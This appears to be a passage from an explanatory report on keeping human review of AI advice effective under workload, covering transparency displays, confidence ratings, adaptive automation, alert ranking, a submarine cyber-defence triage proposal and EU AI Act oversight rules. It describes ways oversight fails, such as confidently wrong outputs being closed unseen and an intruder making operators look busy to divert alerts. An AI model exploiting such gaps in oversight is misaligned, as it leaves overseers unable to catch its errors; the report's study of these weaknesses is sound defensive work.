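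Other formats have done little better. The National Academies committee describes a 1994 experiment that compared ratings shown as percentages, bars, rankings and categories such as "high" and "low". Advice with these ratings didn't significantly improve performance, and most formats slowed people down, though they were slightly faster with categories than with no rating. In another experiment, confidence ratings made pilots less prone to automation bias when dealing with ice on the aircraft, but many of them rejected all low-confidence advice, even when it was right.

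A rating could be more useful to someone who can't check everything. In the 2024 experiment, the "somewhat" label appeared on half of all missions but on 80% of the wrong recommendations. An operator with time to check only half of the advice would therefore cover 80% of the errors by checking those missions, compared with 50% by choosing at random. The experiment didn't test this use, because students had 25 seconds per mission and typically needed only about 11. This use also depends on accurate ratings, and in the loan experiment described earlier, the AI's high-confidence advice was right only half the time.

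Stating what the system is uncertain about may help an operator more than an overall confidence rating. An operator who reads "It is uncertain how fog will affect the vehicle's speed" knows what to check, whereas "60% confident" is only a general reason to be careful. The National Academies committee cites an experiment in which adding uncertainty information to a display that already gave reasons raised correct rejections by 14% and correct acceptances by 2%. No experiment described here directly compared specific statements of uncertainty with overall ratings.

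### Information without a recommendation

People may examine information more carefully if they aren't given a recommendation. A designer could therefore show the system's analysis and leave out its advice. This is meant to make operators more willing to check, but they also have to do more of the work themselves.

In *Deciphering automation transparency*, 142 students did half of their missions with a recommendation and half without one. The recommendations were right 82.5% of the time.

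| | With recommendation | Without recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choices | 89% | 85% |
| Time for a correct choice | 16.1 seconds | 17.4 seconds |
| Correct judgements about whether the information was accurate | 93% | 94% |

Students judged the information slightly better without a recommendation, but the gain was less than one mission in 60, and their choices were worse and slower. Workload didn't differ overall. Extra information improved choices only when it came with a recommendation, although the difference between its effects with and without one was not statistically significant.

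Withholding advice could still be safer, even if it lowers average accuracy. For example, students without advice might be right on 85% of missions, whether or not the aid would have been wrong. Students with advice might be right on 95% of missions when the advice was good and 61% when it was bad, for an average of 89%. The advice would then raise average accuracy but lower it from 85% to 61% on the missions where the aid was wrong. The committee cites research in which people were 30% to 60% more likely to make errors when an AI was wrong than when it gave no advice.

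Designers can also show several acceptable options. In a helicopter route-planning study that the committee describes, pilots tended to follow a single suggested path even when another would have saved fuel and time. They were more likely to choose the best route when the display showed the constraints and several possible paths.

The 2025 experiment allowed 60 seconds per mission and didn't vary workload. The recommendation saved the students time, so going without it would probably be harder on an overloaded operator than it was on them.

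### Messages about trust

Trust-calibration feedback is meant to make people more willing to check when they trust a system too much or too little. *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* tested messages that told people to take their time and check the display. The messages didn't improve accuracy on their own or increase the benefit of high transparency.

A general reminder to take more time over a decision doesn't show a busy operator which part of the display to check, and following it leaves less time for other decisions. A reminder could be more useful if it named a specific fact, such as a weather report that the system hadn't used, but the system would have to detect that omission.

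### Making people work with the information

An interface can require people to respond to each piece of information, so that they can't accept the advice without looking at it. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) tested this with a simulated Mars landing. Participants decided whether to go ahead with a probe's planned trajectory. They saw six charts, called figures of merit, that showed features such as speed, heating and the chance of a successful landing. Some participants only looked at the charts, and others had to mark each one "Good", "Bad" or "Maybe".

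All participants made a decision, saw the AI's recommendation, and then made a final decision. The "AI" was a script that was always right in the first phase and right in 60% of cases in the second. Each phase had 90 participants.

Marking the charts didn't significantly improve decisions in either phase. With the unreliable AI, the results slightly favoured marking, but participants who marked the charts also tended to report more mental demand and frustration. Srivastava and colleagues call the technique effective with unreliable AI at one point, but their later statement that they can't conclude it is useful fits their data better.

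First showing some participants information about satellite positions, weather and the angle of entry worked better. These participants were less likely to agree with the AI's wrong recommendations (p = .0006), but they still agreed with around 40% of them. The extra information also made the task more demanding.

Srivastava and colleagues attribute this benefit partly to showing the context before the recommendation. No group saw the same context after the recommendation, so the study can't show that the order mattered. The AI went wrong only in certain weather, and participants without the context had no weather report. The simplest explanation is that participants could use the added information to spot the AI's errors, as they could with the highlighted path in the maze studies.

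The task had no time limit. For a busy operator, the result favours showing one relevant fact over requiring a response to six charts.

### Deciding first or waiting

Cognitive forcing functions are design features that interrupt quick, intuitive decisions and push people to think more carefully. For example, an interface can require people to give their own answer before it shows the AI's, or make them wait for the advice.

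In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) had 108 people answer 20 questions about planning meals for diabetes. Participants answered each question first alone, then with the AI's answer, and finally with one of six additions, such as an explanation or the AI's confidence. Because everyone answered alone first, the study shows how well people resist wrong advice after forming their own view, but not whether answering alone first improves decisions.

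| | Times this happened | Times the person switched |
|---|---|---|
| Person right at first, AI wrong | 203 | 94 to a wrong answer (46%) |
| Person wrong at first, AI right | 481 | 200 to the right answer (42%) |

Deciding first didn't make people good at judging when to change their minds. They gave up right answers for wrong ones about as readily as they corrected their mistakes. Their accuracy rose from about 65% to 68%, while the AI was right 77.5% of the time.

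Two of the six additions required more thought from participants. One had them enter their own confidence, and the other had the AI ask them questions about its suggestion. Neither significantly improved accuracy. Showing the AI's confidence did (p = .004), but participants were answering the same question for the third time, so some of the gain could have come from extra thinking time. The paper gives conflicting results for text and visual explanations. With only 18 people per addition, the study could have missed moderate benefits.

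Deciding before seeing the advice takes time because the operator has to do the whole task without help. In the 2024 vehicle experiment, students took about 14 seconds to make a correct decision in unaided practice, and about 11 seconds when they later used the Recommender. At the unaided pace, people in the earlier time-pressure experiment, who had 12 seconds, would have run out of time before seeing any advice.

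The evidence under high load is limited. In the emergency medicine research, deciding before seeing the AI's advice slowed people down without making them more accurate. In the drone experiment, the slower AI may have led to better results because it was more accurate. Deciding first therefore looks like a poor default for a busy operator, although it may suit rare decisions with serious consequences when there is enough time.

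### What the National Academies recommended

The National Academies committee's 57 recommendations in 2022 were all research objectives, not design rules. The committee still favoured some ways of presenting information in its discussion, and later experiments are relevant to several of them.

| The committee's view | Experimental support |
|---|---|
| Give operators a live view of what the system is doing | Good for average performance, but weak for catching errors |
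| Use simple, integrated graphics | Some. Symbols on the vehicle graphs saved time, and displays beside components helped nuclear crews |
| Keep long explanations for quieter periods | Expert judgement. None of the experiments here tested the timing |
| Communicate confidence or uncertainty | Mixed. Overall ratings had no net effect in 2024, but specific uncertainty helped in an earlier experiment |
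| Study whether to show information continuously, in sequence or on request | Requests were faster than a fixed sequence, but no more accurate than a constant display |
| Adapt explanations to the person receiving them | Little direct evidence, though people with low attention control gained nothing from a standard display |

The committee also describes a disagreement about when operators should get this information. Some researchers think AI systems that keep learning need better live displays, because an operator's understanding of them will go out of date. Others think operators in demanding situations will be too overloaded to review the system's work, so they should learn about it in training, briefings or reviews after a mission.

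The vehicle experiments support live displays under moderate load, since people still did better with high transparency when they had only 12 seconds. The experiments didn't compare live displays with a briefing. A briefing could teach operators that a system often misses rain, for example, but only a live display can show that it missed the rain on this mission.

### One screen redesigned

This redesign is an untested illustration with invented numbers. A convoy operator has 12 seconds to accept or reject each new route. A panel beside the map shows the recommendation "Take the northern road", a confidence rating of 80%, and a 60-word explanation. At 240 words a minute, the explanation alone takes 15 seconds to read.

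The new screen shows the reason on the map, beside the current road: "Dense fog on current route, reported 20 minutes ago. Open road camera." The operator needs 3 seconds to read this and another 5 to look at the camera, which leaves 4 seconds to spare.

| Change | What it should improve | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The reason appears beside the road | Effort of checking | Some, from the nuclear studies |
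| The report's age comes with a camera link | Success of checking | Indirect. In the convoy experiment, people became more complacent when the message included the report's age |
| The map marks which known conditions the aid used | Effort and success of checking | Indirect, from the symbols on the vehicle graphs |
| A specific doubt replaces "80%" | Willingness and success | Mixed |
| The full explanation moves behind an optional button | Effort of checking | Some, from the comparison with a fixed sequence |

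The marks on the map are meant to expose what the aid overlooked. Suppose the map shows that a flood has closed a bridge on the northern road, but the aid ignored the closure. The bridge symbol then has no mark, so the operator can spot the mistake without comparing the map with a separate graph.

The new screen keeps the recommendation because students in the vehicle task chose faster and more accurately when they had one. It doesn't require the operator to choose a route before seeing the advice, since that could use up all 12 seconds.

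The extra marks could clutter a busy map, and an operator with only 5 seconds still couldn't finish the check. If nobody has reported the flooded bridge, neither screen will show the mistake.

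## How can workload be arranged so that people can still judge AI advice?

Even on the redesigned convoy screen, a check took 8 seconds, so an operator with only 5 seconds couldn't finish it. That operator needs a lighter workload, which an organisation can provide by automating some of the other tasks, giving each person fewer systems to supervise, sending fewer items for review, or adding reviewers. Studies mostly report workload and average performance, so the effect of these measures on how well people catch wrong advice is less certain.

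### Moving tasks when workload rises

Adaptive automation, like that in the army aviators' simulated cockpit, runs as a loop:

1. Sensors or software collect signs of workload. The National Academies committee lists physiological measures, drops in performance, critical events, models of the operator and the passage of time.
2. The system uses these signs to estimate whether the operator has too much or too little to do.
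3. The system takes over a task, hands one back or changes nothing, and the loop starts again.

Whether operators can still judge AI advice depends partly on which task the system takes over. The convoy operator in the earlier example had 70 seconds of work for every minute, including a 20-second route check. If the system answers routine messages that take 15 seconds, the work falls to 55 seconds, leaving time for the route check. If it takes over the route decision instead, the work falls to 50 seconds, but nobody judges the advice.

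The committee cites experiments in which switching between manual and automated control reduced workload, improved joint performance, kept operators more engaged during manual periods and helped them retain their skills. In one experiment, the time spent under automation mainly affected workload, while the degree of automation mainly affected situation awareness. If that holds elsewhere, a designer could reduce a busy operator's workload by leaving moderate automation on for longer, without automating more of the decision.

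The US Air Force already uses a form of adaptive automation in fighter aircraft. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System takes control when it predicts that the plane is about to hit the ground. The committee says the system has saved several lives but may make pilots more complacent. The pilot's workload plays no part in triggering it, so its success doesn't show that a machine can tell when a person is overloaded.

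That estimate is the weakest part of the loop. In *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation*, Midwood (2026) points out that heart rate, brain activity and eye movements can each reflect several processes, and that their meaning varies from person to person. Conklin and colleagues cite laboratory methods that are more than 90% accurate, but these need body-worn sensors and eye trackers.

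A system that takes over when it detects operator overload can make many unnecessary takeovers even if it is 90% accurate. Suppose an operator is overloaded for 100 of 1,000 minutes, and the system classifies 90% of both overloaded and normal minutes correctly. It will flag 90 of the overloaded minutes but also wrongly flag 90 of the 900 normal ones, so half of its takeovers will happen while the operator is coping.

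Midwood warns that a system that abruptly takes control may startle the pilot and make the pilot less willing to rely on it later. He proposes the least intrusive response that works. Weak signs of overload would lead only to more monitoring, and moderate signs to a simpler display or a postponed task. Strong signs, when the consequences could be severe, could justify recommending a transfer of control, or a safety action that the pilot had authorised beforehand. This is a research proposal, and Midwood presents the advantage of gradual, reversible changes as a prediction to test.

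A system that uses a single workload threshold to assign tasks can also switch a task back and forth. When the system takes over the task, the operator's estimated workload falls below the threshold, so the system returns the task and the estimate rises again. Setting a higher threshold for taking tasks than for returning them reduces the switching, but the operator then spends longer away from the task.

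Adaptable automation avoids surprise takeovers by letting the operator decide when to hand over a task. The committee cites a 2021 review which found that adaptable automation generally did better than adaptive automation on workload, performance and preference, although few studies had compared the two. The army aviators also showed better comprehension when handoffs were voluntary, which is consistent with the review. But operators can become too busy to change the settings when they most need help.

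Preparing the handover to automation in advance can reduce workload. In "Playbook" control, the operator chooses from preset behaviours, such as "search this area", and the automation fills in the details. The committee reports that this reduced workload even in unpredictable conditions. It warns, however, that tasks may queue up inside the automation, which could make operators slower to notice when they need to intervene.

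### How many systems one person can supervise

*Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) reports that when one operator controlled four simulated aircraft in calm conditions, workload exceeded the acceptable limit for most of the mission. It cites a 2011 conference paper, but the full account of that research, *Architecture Based Workload Analysis of UAS Multi-Aircraft Control* (McGrogan and Schneider, 2011), gives much lower figures. The operator in that research was also a computer model of a pilot, not a real person.

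The model simulated a pilot of MQ-1B Predators, medium-sized remotely piloted aircraft. It generated tasks and messages at random times and scored the demands of each on seeing, hearing, thinking, speaking and movement. When tasks overlapped, it added a penalty for the conflict between them, following multiple resource theory. Active Predator pilots helped check the tasks and their timing.

Pilots said that flying even one aircraft on a "dynamic" mission, which can involve following a moving target, took them close to their capacity. *Modeling Pilot Workload for Multi-Aircraft Control of an Unmanned Aircraft System* (Colombi, 2011) used a 12-hour simulation of such a mission to set a workload limit. The limit was a score of 60, which workload exceeded about 10% of the time. The table shows how often workload passed that limit in simulated shifts.

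| Aircraft per pilot | Calm surveillance throughout | Calm surveillance with one dynamic event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 2.6% |
| 2 | 0% | 5.9% |
| 4 | 21.5% | 29.3% |

In a more complex mission with four aircraft, workload was above the limit for 36% of the mission after the researchers removed the handovers between shifts. It was above the limit most of the time only while one of the four aircraft had a dynamic event or an emergency. "A majority of the mission" is therefore an overstatement, although 21.5% is still about twice the share for the demanding single-aircraft mission used to set the limit.

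The percentages could be too high or too low. The model counted every task as soon as it arrived, but a real pilot can leave a chat message for later. It also omitted the time pilots need to monitor the aircraft and plan ahead, because nothing in the system prompts those activities.

Adding aircraft raises workload steeply because tasks start to overlap. Suppose each aircraft needs attention 20% of the time, independently of the others. At least two need it at once 4% of the time with two aircraft, 10% with three and 18% with four. An operator of four aircraft has only 80% of a full workload on average, but tasks overlap 4.5 times as often as they do with two aircraft.

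Messages also add to operators' workload. When McGrogan and Schneider removed all communication from a mission with four aircraft, average workload fell by 23 points and the highest peak by 622. An organisation that limits only the number of vehicles could still overload its operators with chat messages.

Opacity also lowers the number of AI agents one person can supervise. If an agent works alone for 9 minutes and then needs a 3-minute check, each cycle lasts 12 minutes, so one operator can supervise at most four agents. If the agent is opaque and the check takes 6 minutes, the cycle lasts 15 minutes and the limit drops to two. Both figures assume that no two agents need attention at the same time, so real limits would be lower.

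Rebensky and colleagues argue that researchers should ask how people and agents can work together, not just how many agents a person can manage. In their experiment, 41 people supervised four simulated aircraft that photographed soldiers, whom participants had to classify as friendly, enemy or neutral. The agents either gave no help, suggested an answer, selected one for the person to confirm, or recorded one that the person could change later.

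Stress and workload were lower, and overall performance was better, with the two most automated versions. But when agents recorded answers without waiting for confirmation, participants had trouble catching the agents' mistakes. They rated the version that required confirmation as the most effective. The researchers excluded six people with extreme scores on trust and distrust, which may have removed some of those most likely to accept or reject everything. There were always four agents, so the experiment can't show whether confirmation would still work with eight.

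Regulators can also limit workload directly. ASSURE (2021), a research alliance that works for the US Federal Aviation Administration, reported that federal rules then prohibited one person from operating several commercial drones at once. Its study was meant to inform possible changes to those rules.

### Fewer alerts and protected time

The quickest way to shorten a list of alerts is to remove those that nobody on duty can act on. Conklin and colleagues describe submarine alerts that only a repair depot can fix, and others that come from the way the system was installed and will never clear. If these stay on the operator's screen, they take up attention and the operator learns to ignore the list.

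The remaining alerts need to be ranked by harm as well as probability. An alert about an outdated printer might have a 95% chance of being a real problem, while a sign of hidden malicious software might have only a 5% chance, so ranking by probability alone would put the printer first. But if the printer would do 2 units of harm and the malicious software 1,000, the expected harm is 1.9 for the printer and 50 for the malicious software.

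Ranking by the AI model's confidence can hide the model's opacity rather than reduce it, because the errors the model is most confident about end up at the bottom of the list, where a busy operator won't look. The loan experiment showed how misleading that confidence can be. An organisation can check for these errors by regularly reviewing a random sample from the bottom of the list.

Even a well-ranked list can be too long to check carefully, so someone has to decide how to divide the reviewer's time. Suppose a reviewer has six hours a day, a careful review takes 10 minutes and the AI system produces 60 items a day. The reviewer can review 36 items carefully or spend six minutes on each of the 60. If careful reviews catch 70% of errors and the 36 items are chosen at random, the reviewer will catch 42% of all errors. Reviewing all 60 catches more errors only if six-minute reviews catch more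 than 42% of them.

Whether reviewers should check fewer items fully or look at every item briefly depends on how long errors take to find. If people must finish the whole check to find an error, as in the deadline model, hurried reviews catch almost nothing. Looking at everything is better if most errors are visible in the first few minutes. An organisation could measure this by planting known errors and timing how long reviewers take to find them. An organisation that reserves time for checks should also state openly how many items will get none, and slow the AI system down if that number is unacceptable.

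### Second reviewers, training and selection

A second reviewer helps most when the two people miss different errors. If each independently catches 60% of errors, together they catch 84%. If both read the same misleading explanation and miss the same errors, together they still catch 60%. People may also check less carefully when they know that someone else will look. If this lowered each person's catch rate to 40%, two independent reviewers would together catch 64%, compared with 60% for one careful reviewer.

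The second reviewer should therefore see different evidence or judge the case before seeing the first reviewer's verdict. This may also apply when the second reviewer is an AI system. In Yan's study of agent permissions, a reviewing model let through about as many overreaching actions as people did. Using both would have helped only where they missed different actions.

Sharing work with a less qualified person has its own risks. McGrogan and Schneider describe a prototype control station in which the pilot lets a sensor operator steer each aircraft within a set area. This frees the pilot during calm periods. But in an emergency, the sensor operator lacks full pilot training and the pilot may not know what that aircraft has been doing. Bringing in a fresh person also takes time. In one simulated mission, shift changes took up 40% of the time when the pilot had four aircraft and 20% when the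 pilot had one.

Training can teach operators to check advice faster and to recognise when a check is worthwhile. Midwood recommends that pilots practise with false alarms, missed detections, lost sensors, conflicting recommendations and recovery from automation failures. This practice could have shown the Patriot crews that their system made mistakes worth checking for. It might also help operators get more out of a detailed display, as practice seemed to do in the vehicle task. Nobody has yet tested Midwood's programme.

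Organisations could also select operators who cope better with competing demands. Amaddio's *The Cognition of Multiaircraft Control (MAC)* considers working memory and attention control as possible predictors of how well people handle several aircraft and radio messages. The finding that only people with higher attention control benefited from transparency gives some reason to try this.

The gain from selecting operators by test is probably modest. If test scores correlate at 0.3 with performance and an organisation hires the top half of applicants, the average recruit will perform about 0.24 standard deviations better than the average applicant. Even operators who score well can have two aircraft that need attention at once, so selection can't replace a limit on workload.

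### A submarine system that matches review to capacity

Conklin and colleagues combine several of these measures in their proposal for submarine cyber-defence. In their concept, a Fire Control Technician, the sailor who runs the combat control system, also watches for attacks on a network of nearly a thousand devices. An AI system investigates the alerts and writes a reasoning trace for each one.

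The system would estimate the risk of each trace from signs such as the model's confidence and the trace's length. It would estimate the technician's capacity from records the submarine already keeps, so the crew wouldn't have to wear sensors. More than 15 nearby vessels, an open torpedo tube, or three or more manoeuvres in the past hour would each count as high load. The system would also keep a separate estimate of exposure to attack, which would rise whenever outside communications were active.

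For each trace, the system would then choose one of four actions:

- handle the alert automatically and log it
- ask the technician to spot-check the riskiest step
- ask for a full audit of the whole trace
- escalate the case to cyber specialists on shore, if the submarine can communicate

High load would raise the bar for showing low-value alerts to the technician. High exposure would lower the bar, whatever the load.

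In this invented example, the software reports a possible rootkit, a program that hides an intruder's presence, on one of the combat computers. The AI's eight-step trace ends with the conclusion that a scheduled update caused the suspicious file changes, but the update ended an hour before the files changed.

| | Low load | High load, radio silence | High load, radio link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation | Deep water, 3 vessels nearby, no recent manoeuvres | Near the surface, 18 vessels nearby, 4 manoeuvres in an hour | Same traffic, communications active |
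| Time available for reviews | 20 minutes an hour | 2 minutes an hour | 2 minutes an hour |
| Action if the risk score is 0.6 | Full audit (10 minutes) | Spot check (30 seconds) | Escalation to shore |
| Action if the risk score is 0.2 | Spot check | Automatic handling | Spot check, because exposure is high |

When the risk score is 0.6 and load is low, the technician reads all eight steps, compares them with the computer's records and finds that the times don't match. Under high load and radio silence, the system shows only the claim that the changes came from the update, and the technician still catches the mistake by comparing two times. But if the system highlights another step, such as which account changed the files, that step may be correct and the technician will approve the wrong conclusion.

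The bottom row is more dangerous because a model that is confidently wrong may produce a risk score of only 0.2. Under high load and radio silence, the system will then close the alert without showing it to anyone. This way of protecting the technician's attention therefore depends heavily on a risk estimate that the technician has no time to question.

The proposal also has two internal problems. Conklin and colleagues write that the conditions that raise load also cut the submarine off from help. But under their own rules, the technician's load is low when the submarine is in deep water with no link to shore, and it can be higher when the submarine comes up to communicate and has a link. Since high load and isolation don't always occur together, a system has to track them separately. They also list the volume of alerts as a sign of reduced capacity, but elsewhere exclude the volume of non-cyber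 alerts because an attacker might influence it. An intruder who could make the technician look busy might get more alerts handled automatically.

Nobody has tested the design. Conklin and colleagues call their central claim, that the submarine's records can predict when people review less well, "a falsifiable hypothesis rather than a result". They say that if the records predict nothing beyond what the model's confidence already shows, the proposal amounts to ordinary ranking by risk.

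They also acknowledge that the system might get people into the habit of approving without checking. A technician who sees few alerts, each already reduced to one step, may start to assume that the AI has done the work. To counter this, the system keeps every automatically handled trace for later audit and periodically forces a person to review a sample.

A random daily sample of traces would reveal a persistent fault but would probably miss a single intrusion. If the system handles 500 traces a day and 1% are wrong, a reviewer who examines ten at random has about a 10% chance of seeing an error that day. Over 30 days, the chance rises to 95% if the reviewer recognises every error, or to about 78% if they recognise only half.

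Forced reviews also use some of the capacity that the system is meant to save. Scheduling them in quiet periods avoids this, but then they don't measure how well technicians check under pressure. If nearly every forced review ends in approval, technicians could also start approving out of habit. Planting a few known errors in training exercises would give them a reason to check carefully and would show how many errors they catch at different workloads.

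### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, mainly through *Article 14* (European Commission). Providers must supply each system in a way that enables its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand its capacities and limitations, detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias.

These duties address opacity much more directly than overload, since none of them mentions workload or the time a check takes. An organisation could receive a system with clear instructions and a warning about automation bias, and still give each overseer 500 cases a day. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use such systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could include enough time and staff, but the article doesn't set a workload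 limit.

*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. Workload is part of that context, and deployers control most of it. Awareness alone also seems unlikely to solve the problem, since reminders to check carefully didn't improve accuracy in the vehicle task.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) addresses another difficulty, which is deciding when oversight is good enough. An arrangement could pass a test with one overseer and a light workload but fail when the workload is heavy. A more informative test would include wrong outputs and compare how often overseers correctly reject them at normal and peak workloads.

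Some training duties already apply. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that, under a 2026 amendment, organisations must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but no longer have to ensure that it reaches a sufficient level. People who oversee high-risk systems will still need to be competent to do so.

The same amendment postponed the high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems in the areas listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, credit and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) confirms that the new dates apply to deployers as well as providers.

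Technical standards could still turn the general wording into something an organisation can measure. The October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports that only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared and that the rest were still in development. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the high-risk rules apply from fixed dates, regardless of when the standards arrive. Systems on the market before those dates generally fall under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, so many operators may keep working with systems that the oversight provisions don't cover.
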